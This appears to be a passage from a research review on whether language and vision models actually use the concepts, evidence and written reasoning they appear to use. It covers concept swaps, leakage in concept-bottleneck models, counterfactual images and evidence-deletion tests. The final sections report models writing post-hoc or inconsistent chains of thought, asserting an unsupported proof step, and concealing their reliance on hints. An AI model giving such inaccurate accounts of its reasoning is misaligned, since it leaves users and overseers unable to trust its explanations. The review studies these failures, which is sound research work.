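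A model can also represent a concept without using it for the task, as with the quotient in Darade and Thorat's arithmetic models. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens coordinates. The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the same language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the name of the passage's language appeared in the lens about as often in every task.

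For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. At its most severe, this reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text or finding an answer in a passage. It also harmed performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They suggest that writing out the working let the model write down intermediate results instead of holding them internally.

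By the same logic, removing these directions should do more harm to a model that derives "wombats are warm-blooded" from "wombats are mammals" than to one that recalls a stored sentence about wombats. But the removal also greatly reduced scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, many of which need only a single fact, so it can't cleanly distinguish derived answers from remembered ones.

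### Shortcuts and layers out of order

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) contains comments on the research from outside experts invited by Anthropic. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, finds the evidence for an internal store of intermediate results convincing. He also describes a way swaps could succeed without two-step reasoning.

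A model asked "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" could answer Paris without first identifying France and then looking up its capital. The vector for Paris might be roughly the vector for France plus a general direction meaning "capital city". The model could connect champagne with Frenchness, separately work out that it needs a capital, and add the two to get Paris. Swapping France for China would then give Beijing, even though the model had never taken those two steps. This is close to the direct associations that Lin and colleagues found in small models.

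Nanda thinks this unlikely in Claude because of the difference in timing. If the model represented France and Paris as the same Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally well at the same depth. When he and two colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the bridge entity at every depth. He suspects that their questions were too easy, with many pairs like France and Paris. They reproduced a result about translation but not the ones about arithmetic and planned rhymes, possibly because of experimental error or the model's weaker abilities. To show that a model reasons in two steps, researchers therefore need to compare a successful swap of the bridge entity with a swap of the answer, and on Qwen that comparison didn't support the two-step account.

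In the arithmetic example, the intermediate results became readable in the expected order. But *Layer-Order Inversion*, from January 2026, reports that on two-hop questions the answer can become readable in earlier layers than the bridge entity. This looks odd if the model has to find Texas before it can find Austin.

Nanda's account of how models recall facts suggests one explanation. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and many other associations at once, before it can tell which one it will need. Similarly, a model that reads "Dallas" might look up Austin among many other associations, and only later select it as the capital. The early appearance of "Austin" would then show that it was a candidate, not that the model had already answered the question. This is less likely in arithmetic, where the model doesn't associate 4 and 17 with 49 until it has done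 the calculation.

This explanation means that an unexpected order isn't proof of a shortcut. But it doesn't establish the two-step account, because a model could select Austin from those associations without using Texas. To find out whether the answer depends on Texas, researchers still have to change the model's representation of Texas at different layers and observe the effect on the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues list several relevant limits of the lens. It covers only concepts named by a single token, so some of the failed swaps may have missed the model's own version of the concept. Some of its readings make no sense to a human reader. It also lists separate words without showing how they are connected, so finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" in an activation doesn't establish that the model has represented the statement that spiders have eight legs.

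The lens typically finds about 25 active words at each position, but the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out in the commentary that many of these may be facets of a single object or scene. The words are therefore not a list of premises. Interventions have a further problem, Nanda notes, because each lens direction is only an approximation. Strengthening a direction to make up for what it misses also strengthens whatever else it contains.

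### A circuit for syllogisms

A syllogism states its premises in the prompt, whereas a two-hop question relies on facts stored in the model's weights. A model could therefore, in principle, complete a syllogism from its form alone, whatever the words mean. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a mechanism that does this in GPT-2 Medium, an early model with 345 million weights. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured how much higher the model scored the correct term C than the middle term B.

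They then replaced the second B with a letter that appeared nowhere else, so the premises no longer connected. While the model processed this altered version, they replaced parts of its activations with those from the intact version to see which parts restored its preference for C. This pointed to a handful of *attention heads*, the separate units within an attention layer that each move information differently. Kim and colleagues describe four stages.

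1. Some early heads favour B, because the prompt has already said "All A are B".
2. Others detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. One head in the middle of the network uses this information to lower the score of B.
4. Later heads carry information about the terms to the end of the prompt, where C now scores higher than B.

When the researchers replaced the outputs of these heads with their averages, the model performed worse. When they kept these heads intact and replaced the outputs of all the others with averages, its performance was fully restored. They describe the circuit as both necessary and sufficient for syllogisms made of letters. They found similar suppression of the middle term in other small models, including a version of Llama with 1 billion weights, although it occurred at a different position in Qwen models.

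The model first leans towards repeating a premise and then suppresses the repeated term. Kim and colleagues call this a form of error correction, and note that a human expert would reason differently. The procedure doesn't depend on what "all" means. After "All A are B. All C are B", suppressing the repeated B could also favour C, although it doesn't follow that all A are C. The researchers tested how far the circuit generalised on 15 forms of syllogism, all valid, so the test couldn't reveal such mistakes. The model preferred the correct term to the middle term at least 60 per cent of the time on only four of these forms, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four.

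With real words in place of letters, the circuit remained necessary. It recovered much of the model's performance on syllogisms with true premises, but not on those with false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are", so other heads were evidently contributing. Kim and colleagues then changed only the subject ("pilots" in this example), which should not affect the choice between "blond" and "people". The gap between the two scores didn't change on average with letters, but it fell by 0.66 with words, varying widely between examples (±1.27). They conclude that knowledge from pretraining contaminates a mechanism that otherwise ignores content.

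### When a believable conclusion looks valid

People have a similar weakness, called *belief bias*. They tend to accept a bad argument if they find its conclusion believable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured this in ten newer models, with between 4 billion and 32 billion weights. The test used 1,280 syllogisms covering every combination of premises in classical logic. Half had a true conclusion and half had a false one. One valid argument was: "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Some dogs are cats."

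The table gives the percentage of arguments that Qwen2.5-32B classified correctly as valid or invalid.

| Argument | Conclusion | Answering directly | After a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid | False | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid | True | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| Invalid | False | 98.0 | 100.0 |

When the model answered directly, it did 39 percentage points better on valid arguments if the conclusion was true, and about 31 points better on invalid arguments if the conclusion was false. The researchers measure bias as the average of the two gaps, which was 35 points. Writing out a chain of thought first reduced the bias to about 10 points.

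To look for the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a direction for validity by taking the average activation just before the model called an argument valid and subtracting the average just before it called one invalid. They computed a direction for plausibility in the same way, from the model's judgements of whether single statements were true. In the layers where these directions controlled the answers, their cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models studied most closely, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The validity direction was much less similar to two control directions, one for harmless requests and one for whether one category includes another.

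Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in late layers often reversed the model's judgment of validity, and the validity direction could reverse its judgment of whether a statement was true. Across models and prompts, bias tended to be greater when the two directions were more similar.

The researchers measured both directions just before the model gave its verdict, and "valid" and "true" are both words of approval, so part of the overlap could represent a favourable verdict of any kind rather than the concepts themselves. The control tasks also had two possible answers, but neither "hypernym" nor "harmless" expresses agreement in quite the way that "valid" and "true" do. Having models write a chain of thought first greatly reduced the bias but left the overlap about as large, so the overlap can't explain the whole bias.

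Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias by adding a vector that shifted activations from the plausibility task towards the validity task. In Qwen2.5-32B, the bias fell from 35 points to 7, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was true.

They suspect, but didn't test, that the models conflate validity with truth because of their training data. Most valid written arguments have true premises, so models see few with false ones. Experiments with controlled training data could test this explanation. If it is right, the models have learned a reasonable generalisation about written arguments, which fails on arguments constructed to separate validity from truth.

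### Use and truth

Replacing the model's representation of Texas with one of California tests whether the model would have named a different capital if it had represented a different state. When the answer changes as predicted, and comparisons rule out explanations such as Frenchness, that is good evidence that "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" faithfully describes at least part of the computation.

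A failed swap is harder to interpret. The researchers may have used the wrong direction for the concept, or the model may have produced the same answer by another route. The 30 per cent of swaps that failed in Sonnet 4.5 therefore don't show that the model took a shortcut on 30 per cent of the questions.

Even a successful swap doesn't show that the premise is true. After Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider with an ant, the model in effect reasoned from the false premise that the animal that spins webs is an ant, and it correctly derived "6" from that premise.

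A false premise that the model learned in training would pass the same test. Suppose a model had learned from careless text that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It would answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of the country that contains Perth. The lens might find "Australia", and swapping Australia for Canada might change the answer to "Ottawa". The rationale "Perth is in Australia, and the capital of Australia is Sydney" would be faithful to how the model reached its answer, but unsound because the capital is Canberra.

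The error would also make the test miss swaps that worked, because researchers count a swap as successful only if the model gives the correct answer for the new concept. If they asked about Toronto and swapped Canada for Australia, they would expect "Canberra". The model would say "Sydney", and they would record a failure even though it had used the new country to produce its answer.

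## Vision models tested with images that break a rule

Researchers can also test what an answer depends on by changing the input, which doesn't require access to the model's activations. Suppose somebody shows a *vision-language model*, which takes pictures as well as text, a photograph of a dog and asks how many legs the animal has. "Four" fits both the picture and the generalisation that dogs have four legs, so the right answer doesn't reveal which the model relied on. A *counterfactual image* is one that researchers have altered so that the usual answer is wrong. If the dog has five legs, "four" fits only the generalisation and "five" fits only the picture. "Six" fits neither, which suggests that the model miscounted or guessed.

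### A fifth leg

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made rule-breaking images for seven tasks. For the leg-counting task, they had one model list 100 well-known animals and another draw each animal from the side and then add a leg. They removed poor or debatable pictures by hand, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They saved each of these 91 pictures at three resolutions, making 273 images. The other tasks used altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, optical illusions, and grids in which one cell broke a pattern. The counting questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

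Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly, although this check used only 66 images. The table gives their average results on the altered images, in per cent.

| Counting task | Correct answers | Usual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Logo elements | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3 | 88.9 |
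| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Marks in the odd cell of a grid | 22.4 | 43.5 |

Vo and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 17.05 per cent across all seven tasks. That average includes the illusions, where half the images were unaltered and a guess is right half the time. Mean accuracy on the six tasks in the table is 11.4 per cent. About nine in ten of the wrong answers on those six tasks were the usual ones, and on the leg task the share was 96 per cent.

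Telling the models to double-check their answers hardly helped, raising the seven-task average by 2.7 percentage points. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised it by 1.9.

These results show a strong *prior*, an expectation that the model has before it uses what is in the image. But the prior can't be the whole problem. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, correct answers rose from 17 to 38 per cent and usual answers fell from 76 to 35 per cent, while answers that were neither rose from about 7 to 27 per cent. They also showed o4-mini labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, with a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It then gave the usual number only 13 per cent of the time, down from 97, but it gave the correct number only 8 per cent of the time. Most of its answers were wrong in some other way. GPT-4.1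 did much better with the same help, with correct answers rising from 10 to 61 per cent.

Models that locate things before counting them were far more accurate on legs. Moondream-2B has only 2 billion weights, but it got 74 per cent right in a mode that outputs a coordinate for each leg it finds. The researchers took the number of coordinates as its answer, so anyone could check each one against the picture. The larger Molmo-72B was right 90 per cent of the time when it pointed at the legs. Pointing doesn't work for every kind of image, since Moondream-2B scored below 2 per cent on game boards and zero on the grids. Telling ordinary models to locate each leg before counting raised their average accuracy on legs by less than one percentage point.

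### Four ears on a rabbit

Some of these tasks required counting 19 lines on a Go board or about 30 chess pieces, which is hard even without a misleading expectation. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) therefore kept most counts small. They generated 554 pairs of images covering 379 subjects and checked every pair by hand. One pair shows a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four.

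The 16 models tested chose from four options and were right on 91.6 per cent of ordinary images and 49.5 per cent of altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. On altered images, the models gave the usual count 39.1 per cent of the time and another wrong count 11.4 per cent of the time, so the usual count made up 77 per cent of their errors. If they had erred at random, it would have made up a third, because it was one of the three wrong options. The results were similar when the models had to supply a number themselves.

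The comparison slightly favours people. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 annotators, all of whom had passed a screening test that included a three-legged cat and a two-tailed dog, so they knew that odd images might come up. But when Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered, the models' accuracy rose only to 53.8 per cent, so the lack of a warning explains little of the gap.

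The models were much worse at noticing missing parts than extra ones. They gave the usual count for 64 to 67 per cent of images with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36 per cent of images with parts added. Vo and colleagues found larger open models more likely to give the usual answer than smaller ones from the same family, but Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in every open family except Gemma-3. They tested newer models and a different set of images, either of which could explain the difference.

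### Evidence in the activations

A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog may not have detected the fifth leg, or it may have detected the leg but not used it in its answer. To find out which, Vo and colleagues trained probes on a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The model has a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors, and a language model that takes those vectors as input.

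A probe of the encoder's output was right 95.3 per cent of the time. Probe accuracy was still 89.1 per cent at the last layer of the language model, just before the answer. The model itself was right 49.7 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and it answered "four" for 99.4 per cent of the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

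The information evidently reached the last layer in some form, but there are two reasons to doubt the conclusion. First, a second round of image editing had added the extra legs, so the probes might have detected traces of the editing instead of the leg. Second, the model also did poorly on plain rectangles drawn by a program, with no animal to suggest a number. Probes told four rectangles from five almost perfectly, while the model was right only 65.5 per cent of the time. It seems to be poor at using this kind of information even when no prior competes with it.

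Alzahrani and colleagues studied attention instead. A vision-language model divides an image into patches and represents each as one or more tokens, so researchers can measure how much the position that produces the answer attends to the patches showing, say, the rabbit's ears. Those patches received 35.2 per cent more attention on correct answers than on wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6 per cent more in Gemma-3-4B.

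This is only a correlation, since ears that are easy to see might both attract attention and be easy to count. The researchers therefore increased the attention directly. Attention weights come from scores called logits, and adding log α to the logits of chosen patches multiplies their weights by α before the model rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If a head gives the ears a tenth of its attention and α is 3, their new share is

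$$\frac{3 \times 0.1}{3 \times 0.1 + 0.9} = 0.25$$

In some settings the researchers also blocked attention to the rest of the image. They changed only the 5 to 10 per cent of attention heads that already attended most to the relevant parts. Accuracy on altered images rose in all 14 open models, by 3.3 points on average.

So the models were neglecting some usable evidence. But the gain is small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered images. It is also probably an overestimate, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and kept the best. They call it an upper bound themselves. They also say the method adds no information, which isn't quite right, because they used hand-drawn boxes to mark where the model should look.

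Two further tests suggest that recognising a parrot in the picture is enough to bring up "two legs", as the word "Dallas" may bring up "Austin". Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models can produce the usual number without being given the name. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, presumably because it made the subject harder to recognise.

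### Newer models

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which averaged 30.7 per cent over the seven tasks, with 84.7 per cent on chess pieces and 4.8 per cent on legs. *CounterCount* includes two closed models from mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9 per cent, but fell to 47.5 per cent on altered ones, behind the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1). The researchers ran these tests with reasoning switched off. Turning it on for four open models added only 3.8 points, but they didn't try it with the closed models.

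Weak counting alone probably doesn't explain Sonnet 5's result. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), it counted arrays of fewer than 60 plain dots exactly right 72 per cent of the time and missed by one dot on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro was exactly right 96 per cent of the time. Dots are easier to separate than legs, though, so the two tasks are only roughly comparable.

At least one developer may have largely solved the older test. AnotherWrapper's *Vlmsarebiased leaderboard* (2026), a third-party index, lists scores of 83.6 per cent for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro and 68.3 per cent for Seed 2.1 Turbo. A secondary listing is weak evidence, and the scores would not be comparable with the earlier ones if, for example, the models had used image-cropping tools. Still, images such as five-legged dogs may no longer fool every current model. A high score could also come from training on similar images,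 in which case the model might have learned to expect oddities in such pictures without relying more on visual evidence in general.

The problem extends beyond counting. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that accuracy was lower on altered images than on real ones by 47.4 points for questions about direction and 42.0 points for spatial relations. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) applies paired images to clothing, industrial objects and medical scans, where missing an abnormality could harm patients.

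### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Researchers found similar faults in image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list, well before they tested vision-language models. They often name these faults after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small involuntary movements by its questioners.

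In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues described a classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard collection. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horses, and adding it to a picture of a car made the classifier label the picture as a horse. The same year, Geirhos and colleagues reported that common classifiers relied heavily on texture, so they labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

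Shortcuts like these are also learned generalisations. "Pictures with this tag show horses" was true of the collection, and a test on more pictures from the same collection would have confirmed it, but it is useless as a general premise about horses. To expose the shortcut, researchers had to separate the tag from the horse, just as adding a fifth leg separates what a picture shows from the usual count.

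In the grid task, Vo and colleagues applied this test to patterns they had invented, so no model could have memorised them. The number of marks in each cell depended on the cell's distance from the edge, except in one odd cell. When models miscounted the marks in that cell, 56 per cent of their answers were the number that fitted the pattern. In those cases, the models had picked up the pattern from the image and applied it to the cell that broke it.

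### Models that must give their reasons first

A *concept-bottleneck model* is a classifier built to decide through concepts that people can name. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues used this design to identify birds from features such as wing colour, and to grade arthritis from features of knee X-rays. The first stage, g, turns an image x into a list of concept scores, and the second stage, f, has access only to those scores:

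$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

Here ĉ is the list of scores and ŷ is the label. If the score for "black wings" is wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the label changes. The design seems to guarantee that the scores faithfully explain the label, because the model computes the label from them alone.

The guarantee covers the scores but not what people take them to mean. A score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and it can carry more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this *concept leakage*.

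Suppose a model has to tell dogs from cats using only the concept "has four legs", which is true of every animal in its training data and so can't distinguish them. If the first stage gives cats a score of 0.98 for this concept and dogs a score of 0.93, the second stage can still label every animal correctly by calling everything below 0.955 a dog. The model's stated reason would be "it has four legs, so it is a dog", even though the label depends on the small difference between the scores.

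Training can encourage this. When developers train both stages together, they typically minimise the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ is a number they choose. With the usual logarithmic loss, scoring every animal 0.98 gives a concept error of −log 0.98 ≈ 0.020. Lowering the score for dogs to 0.93 raises their error to 0.073, so if half the animals are dogs, the average rises by

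$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.073 - 0.020) \approx 0.026$$

In return, the label error can fall from log 2 ≈ 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to nearly zero. Hiding the label therefore lowers the total error unless λ is above about 26. Even a larger λ might not prevent the hiding, because a smaller gap between the scores would add less to the total error and a more sensitive second stage could still detect it.

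Leakage can also occur when developers train the two stages separately. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones in a set with no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, but the second stage could still use their scores to do better than chance. The score for "is a 4" depends on the digit's shape, which also gives information about which other digit it might be.

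An intervention might not expose leakage. In the cat and dog model, changing the score from 0.93 to 0.98 changes the label from dog to cat, which confirms that the label depends on the score but not that it depends on legs. A better check is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage uses it. The cat and dog model would then do no better than chance. But rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, such as a score of 0.6 for a wing partly in shadow, so a drop in accuracy isn't proof of leakage.

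Rounding the concept scores doesn't detect a model that works out the concepts from the label. When Koh and colleagues prepared their bird data, they labelled every bird with the features that annotators had most often recorded for its species. If most crows were recorded as having black wings, every crow was labelled that way, whatever its photograph showed. A first stage trained on such data could learn to recognise a crow and then report the features that crows usually have. Its scores would be nearly always right, and so close to 0 or 1 that rounding would barely change them. But "it has black wings, so it is a crow" would reverse the order of the computation, and the reported wing colour would add no evidence beyond whatever had already identified the bird. A picture of a white crow would be a good test, because such a model would still report black wings. Written rationales can also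 be worked out from the answers they appear to support.

### When the usual answer is the better one

Relying on a prior is often reasonable. If a photograph of a dog is blurred and shows only three legs clearly, the fourth is probably hidden behind another. Bayes' rule gives the balance between the expectation and the evidence. Let s be the observation that the picture seems to show three legs:

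$$\frac{P(\text{three}\mid s)}{P(\text{four}\mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{three})}{P(\text{four})} \times \frac{P(s\mid\text{three})}{P(s\mid\text{four})}$$

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strongly the picture supports three legs over four. Suppose 1 in 200 photographed dogs has three legs and the rest have four. Suppose also that in blurred pictures, 90 per cent of three-legged dogs and 30 per cent of four-legged dogs appear to have three legs. When a dog appears to have three legs, the likelihood ratio is then 3 and the probability that it really has three is about 1.5 per cent, so "four" is the right answer. In sharp pictures taken from a good angle, suppose the rates are 99 per cent and 1 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is then 9,900 and the probability rises to 98 per cent, so a model that still answers "four" is wrong to do so.

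The prior should also fit the situation. If half the dogs in a test have three legs, the blurred picture alone makes three legs 75 per cent likely. A warning that some images are altered is a reason to adjust the prior, but the models in *CounterCount* adjusted only slightly.

The same calculation complicates the finding about the vision encoder. A probe that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, gives a likelihood ratio of about 20. Even if 1 in 200 dogs had five legs, far more than really do, a positive reading would make a fifth leg only about 9 per cent likely. A model with no better evidence would be right to answer "four", even though it contains evidence of a fifth leg. Some images may give much clearer readings than the average, so this doesn't justify that answer in every case.

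People also rely more on the prior when they have less time to look. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people the animal pictures for a fixed time. Those who had 0.2 seconds counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50 per cent of the time and gave the usual number 34 per cent of the time. Those who had two seconds were right 94 per cent of the time and gave the usual number 5 per cent of the time. The pictures were therefore clear enough to usually outweigh the prior when people had time to look.

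A model should sometimes answer from its prior even when the image contradicts it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks either what colour the object is or what colour it usually is. For the strawberry, "red" is the right answer only to the second question.

Even a well-chosen prior causes errors if somebody uses the answer as fresh evidence. A vet can't find out how many dogs have three legs from a model that answers "four" because dogs usually have four. Its answers would only repeat the generalisation the vet wanted to check. A milder version can arise in medicine. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 100 patients and a scan multiplies the odds of it by 99, so that the patient has an even chance of having it. If a model reports 50 per cent, which already accounts for how rare the disease is, a doctor who allows for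 its rarity again will arrive at 1 per cent. To avoid this, the doctor needs to know how strongly the scan alone favours the disease.

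## Tests of whether evidence and written reasoning lead to the answer

Researchers can use a counterfactual image, in which the evidence has been changed, to see whether the answer changes too. With text, they can also delete the evidence. For example, a prompt might contain one passage saying that Dallas is in Texas and another saying that Austin is the capital of Texas, then ask for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If the model still answers "Austin" without the first passage, it didn't need that passage. It is harder to test whether a model needs its own chain of thought, because the model writes that text and may have determined the answer before it starts writing.

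### Deleting one step at a time

Collections of questions that require several facts often list the passages that support each step. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, tested whether models need those passages. They found the questions that a model answered correctly with all the text available, deleted the evidence for one step, and asked again. Their measure, the *Behavioral Necessity Rate* (BNR), is the average share of these deletions that cost the model its correct answer:

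$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I^+|}\sum_{i\in I^+}\frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h\in H_i}(1-D_{ih})$$

Here I⁺ is the set of questions the model first got right, and H_i is the set of steps in question i. D_ih is 1 if the model still gives the right answer without the evidence for step h, and 0 if it doesn't. Every question counts equally, however many steps it has. If one of two deletions makes the answer wrong in a two-step question, and all four do in a four-step question, the BNR is the average of 50 and 100 per cent, or 75 per cent.

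Any deletion might disturb a model and make it fail, so the researchers separately deleted unrelated text of similar length. The table gives average results, in per cent, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The first three collections are standard, and the last two add misleading chains of facts.

| Collection | Correct with all text | Correct without unrelated text | Correct without one step | BNR |
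|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

On the standard collections, models usually kept their correct answer after a supposedly essential step was removed. They may have remembered the answer, reached it more directly from other text, or supplied the missing fact from memory. For example, a model that learned in training that Dallas is in Texas can still reason in two steps without the passage saying so. A low BNR therefore shows that the model didn't need the passage, but not that it took a shortcut.

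Tao and colleagues then rewrote the questions so that every step would matter. They replaced real names with invented ones, which models couldn't have memorised, and added competing chains of facts that led to wrong answers. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote the manuscript *Winter Letters*, which is on display at Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at West Museum. Because the text names two museums, a model can't locate the son's manuscript by picking the only museum mentioned.

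Rebuilding 790 MuSiQue questions raised the average BNR from 27.4 to 94.4 per cent. With all the text available, the models still answered 68.5 to 83.5 per cent of the questions correctly. About two-thirds of their wrong answers were the answer at the end of a rival chain. On 216 questions set in long documents, the BNR was above 96 per cent for three models. Accuracy on those questions ranged from 26.1 per cent for Kimi K2.6 to 82.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

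In a comparison on 73 questions, new names and rewritten evidence raised the average BNR from 23.3 to 57.9 per cent, and rival chains raised it to 91.3. Rival chains block shortcuts, but they also supply a ready-made wrong answer. Deleting the sentence about the son leaves only the nephew's chain complete. A switch to "West Museum" then counts the same as a reply that the text doesn't give the answer, so some of the increase may come from models switching to the rival answer.

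Tao and colleagues note that the BNR also doesn't show whether a model used a step internally. A model might need both passages to reach "Harbor Museum" and still write a rationale that wrongly describes how it combined them.

### Asking the question both ways round

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for post-hoc reasoning without altering anything the model wrote. They asked models to compare two things, then swapped the two and asked again in a separate conversation. One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts.

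In the first case, the model's written reasoning was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. In the second, it was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart. Each argument looks plausible by itself, but no single standard supports both.

The researchers put together 4,834 such pairs about places, people, books, films and other subjects, and had each model reason through every question ten times. They flagged a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions.

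1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of the same kind, such as whether one book is shorter than another, the model's answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 per cent.
3. The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that they flagged for each model.

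| Model | Flagged | Model | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretraining only) | 3.25 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
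| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04 |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The lowest rates are also hard to interpret, because if a question has two reasonable readings, a model can answer no both times without contradicting itself. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed their filter for ambiguous questions and, using a deliberately strict standard, judged 2 per cent of them ambiguous. Ambiguity could therefore in principle explain rates below 1 per cent, though not a rate of 13 per cent.

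Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 0.04 per cent is also low partly because the model did not always give a definite answer. With a short thinking budget, at least one of its responses was indefinite on 2,623 of the 9,668 questions. With a long budget, that number fell to 628, but the model sometimes made up reasons for a yes or no that it had not given with the short budget.

Arcuschin and colleagues think models lean towards an answer because of how the question is worded and then find reasons for it. But the wording might affect which facts a model recalls. If mentioning a film first makes the model recall the wrong release date, it could reason faithfully from that date and still contradict its answer when the other film comes first. This could account for many of the flagged pairs. Across the eight models with enough pairs to analyse, the median share of pairs whose only problem was inconsistent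 facts was 52 per cent.

The researchers reply that the changes in the facts are systematic, and that probes can partly detect the leaning before the reasoning begins. The first reply is weaker than it looks, because the third condition allows only pairs in which the errors follow the leaning. The second doesn't settle the matter, since an early leaning could affect which facts the model recalls. Better evidence comes from the median of 18 per cent of pairs in which the model cited consistent facts but changed its argument, as with the salt flat, because differences in recall can't explain those pairs.

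An unsupported step can also lead to a correct answer. Arcuschin and colleagues gave models problems from the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition. One problem is to find the positive whole numbers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its answer, n = 1, was right, but the derivation was unsound. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid, so it could recognise the fault, though it may not have done so while writing.

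### Working back from a hint

Researchers can also provoke post-hoc reasoning by suggesting an answer. Anthropic added hints to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and found that when the models used a hint, they often didn't mention it.

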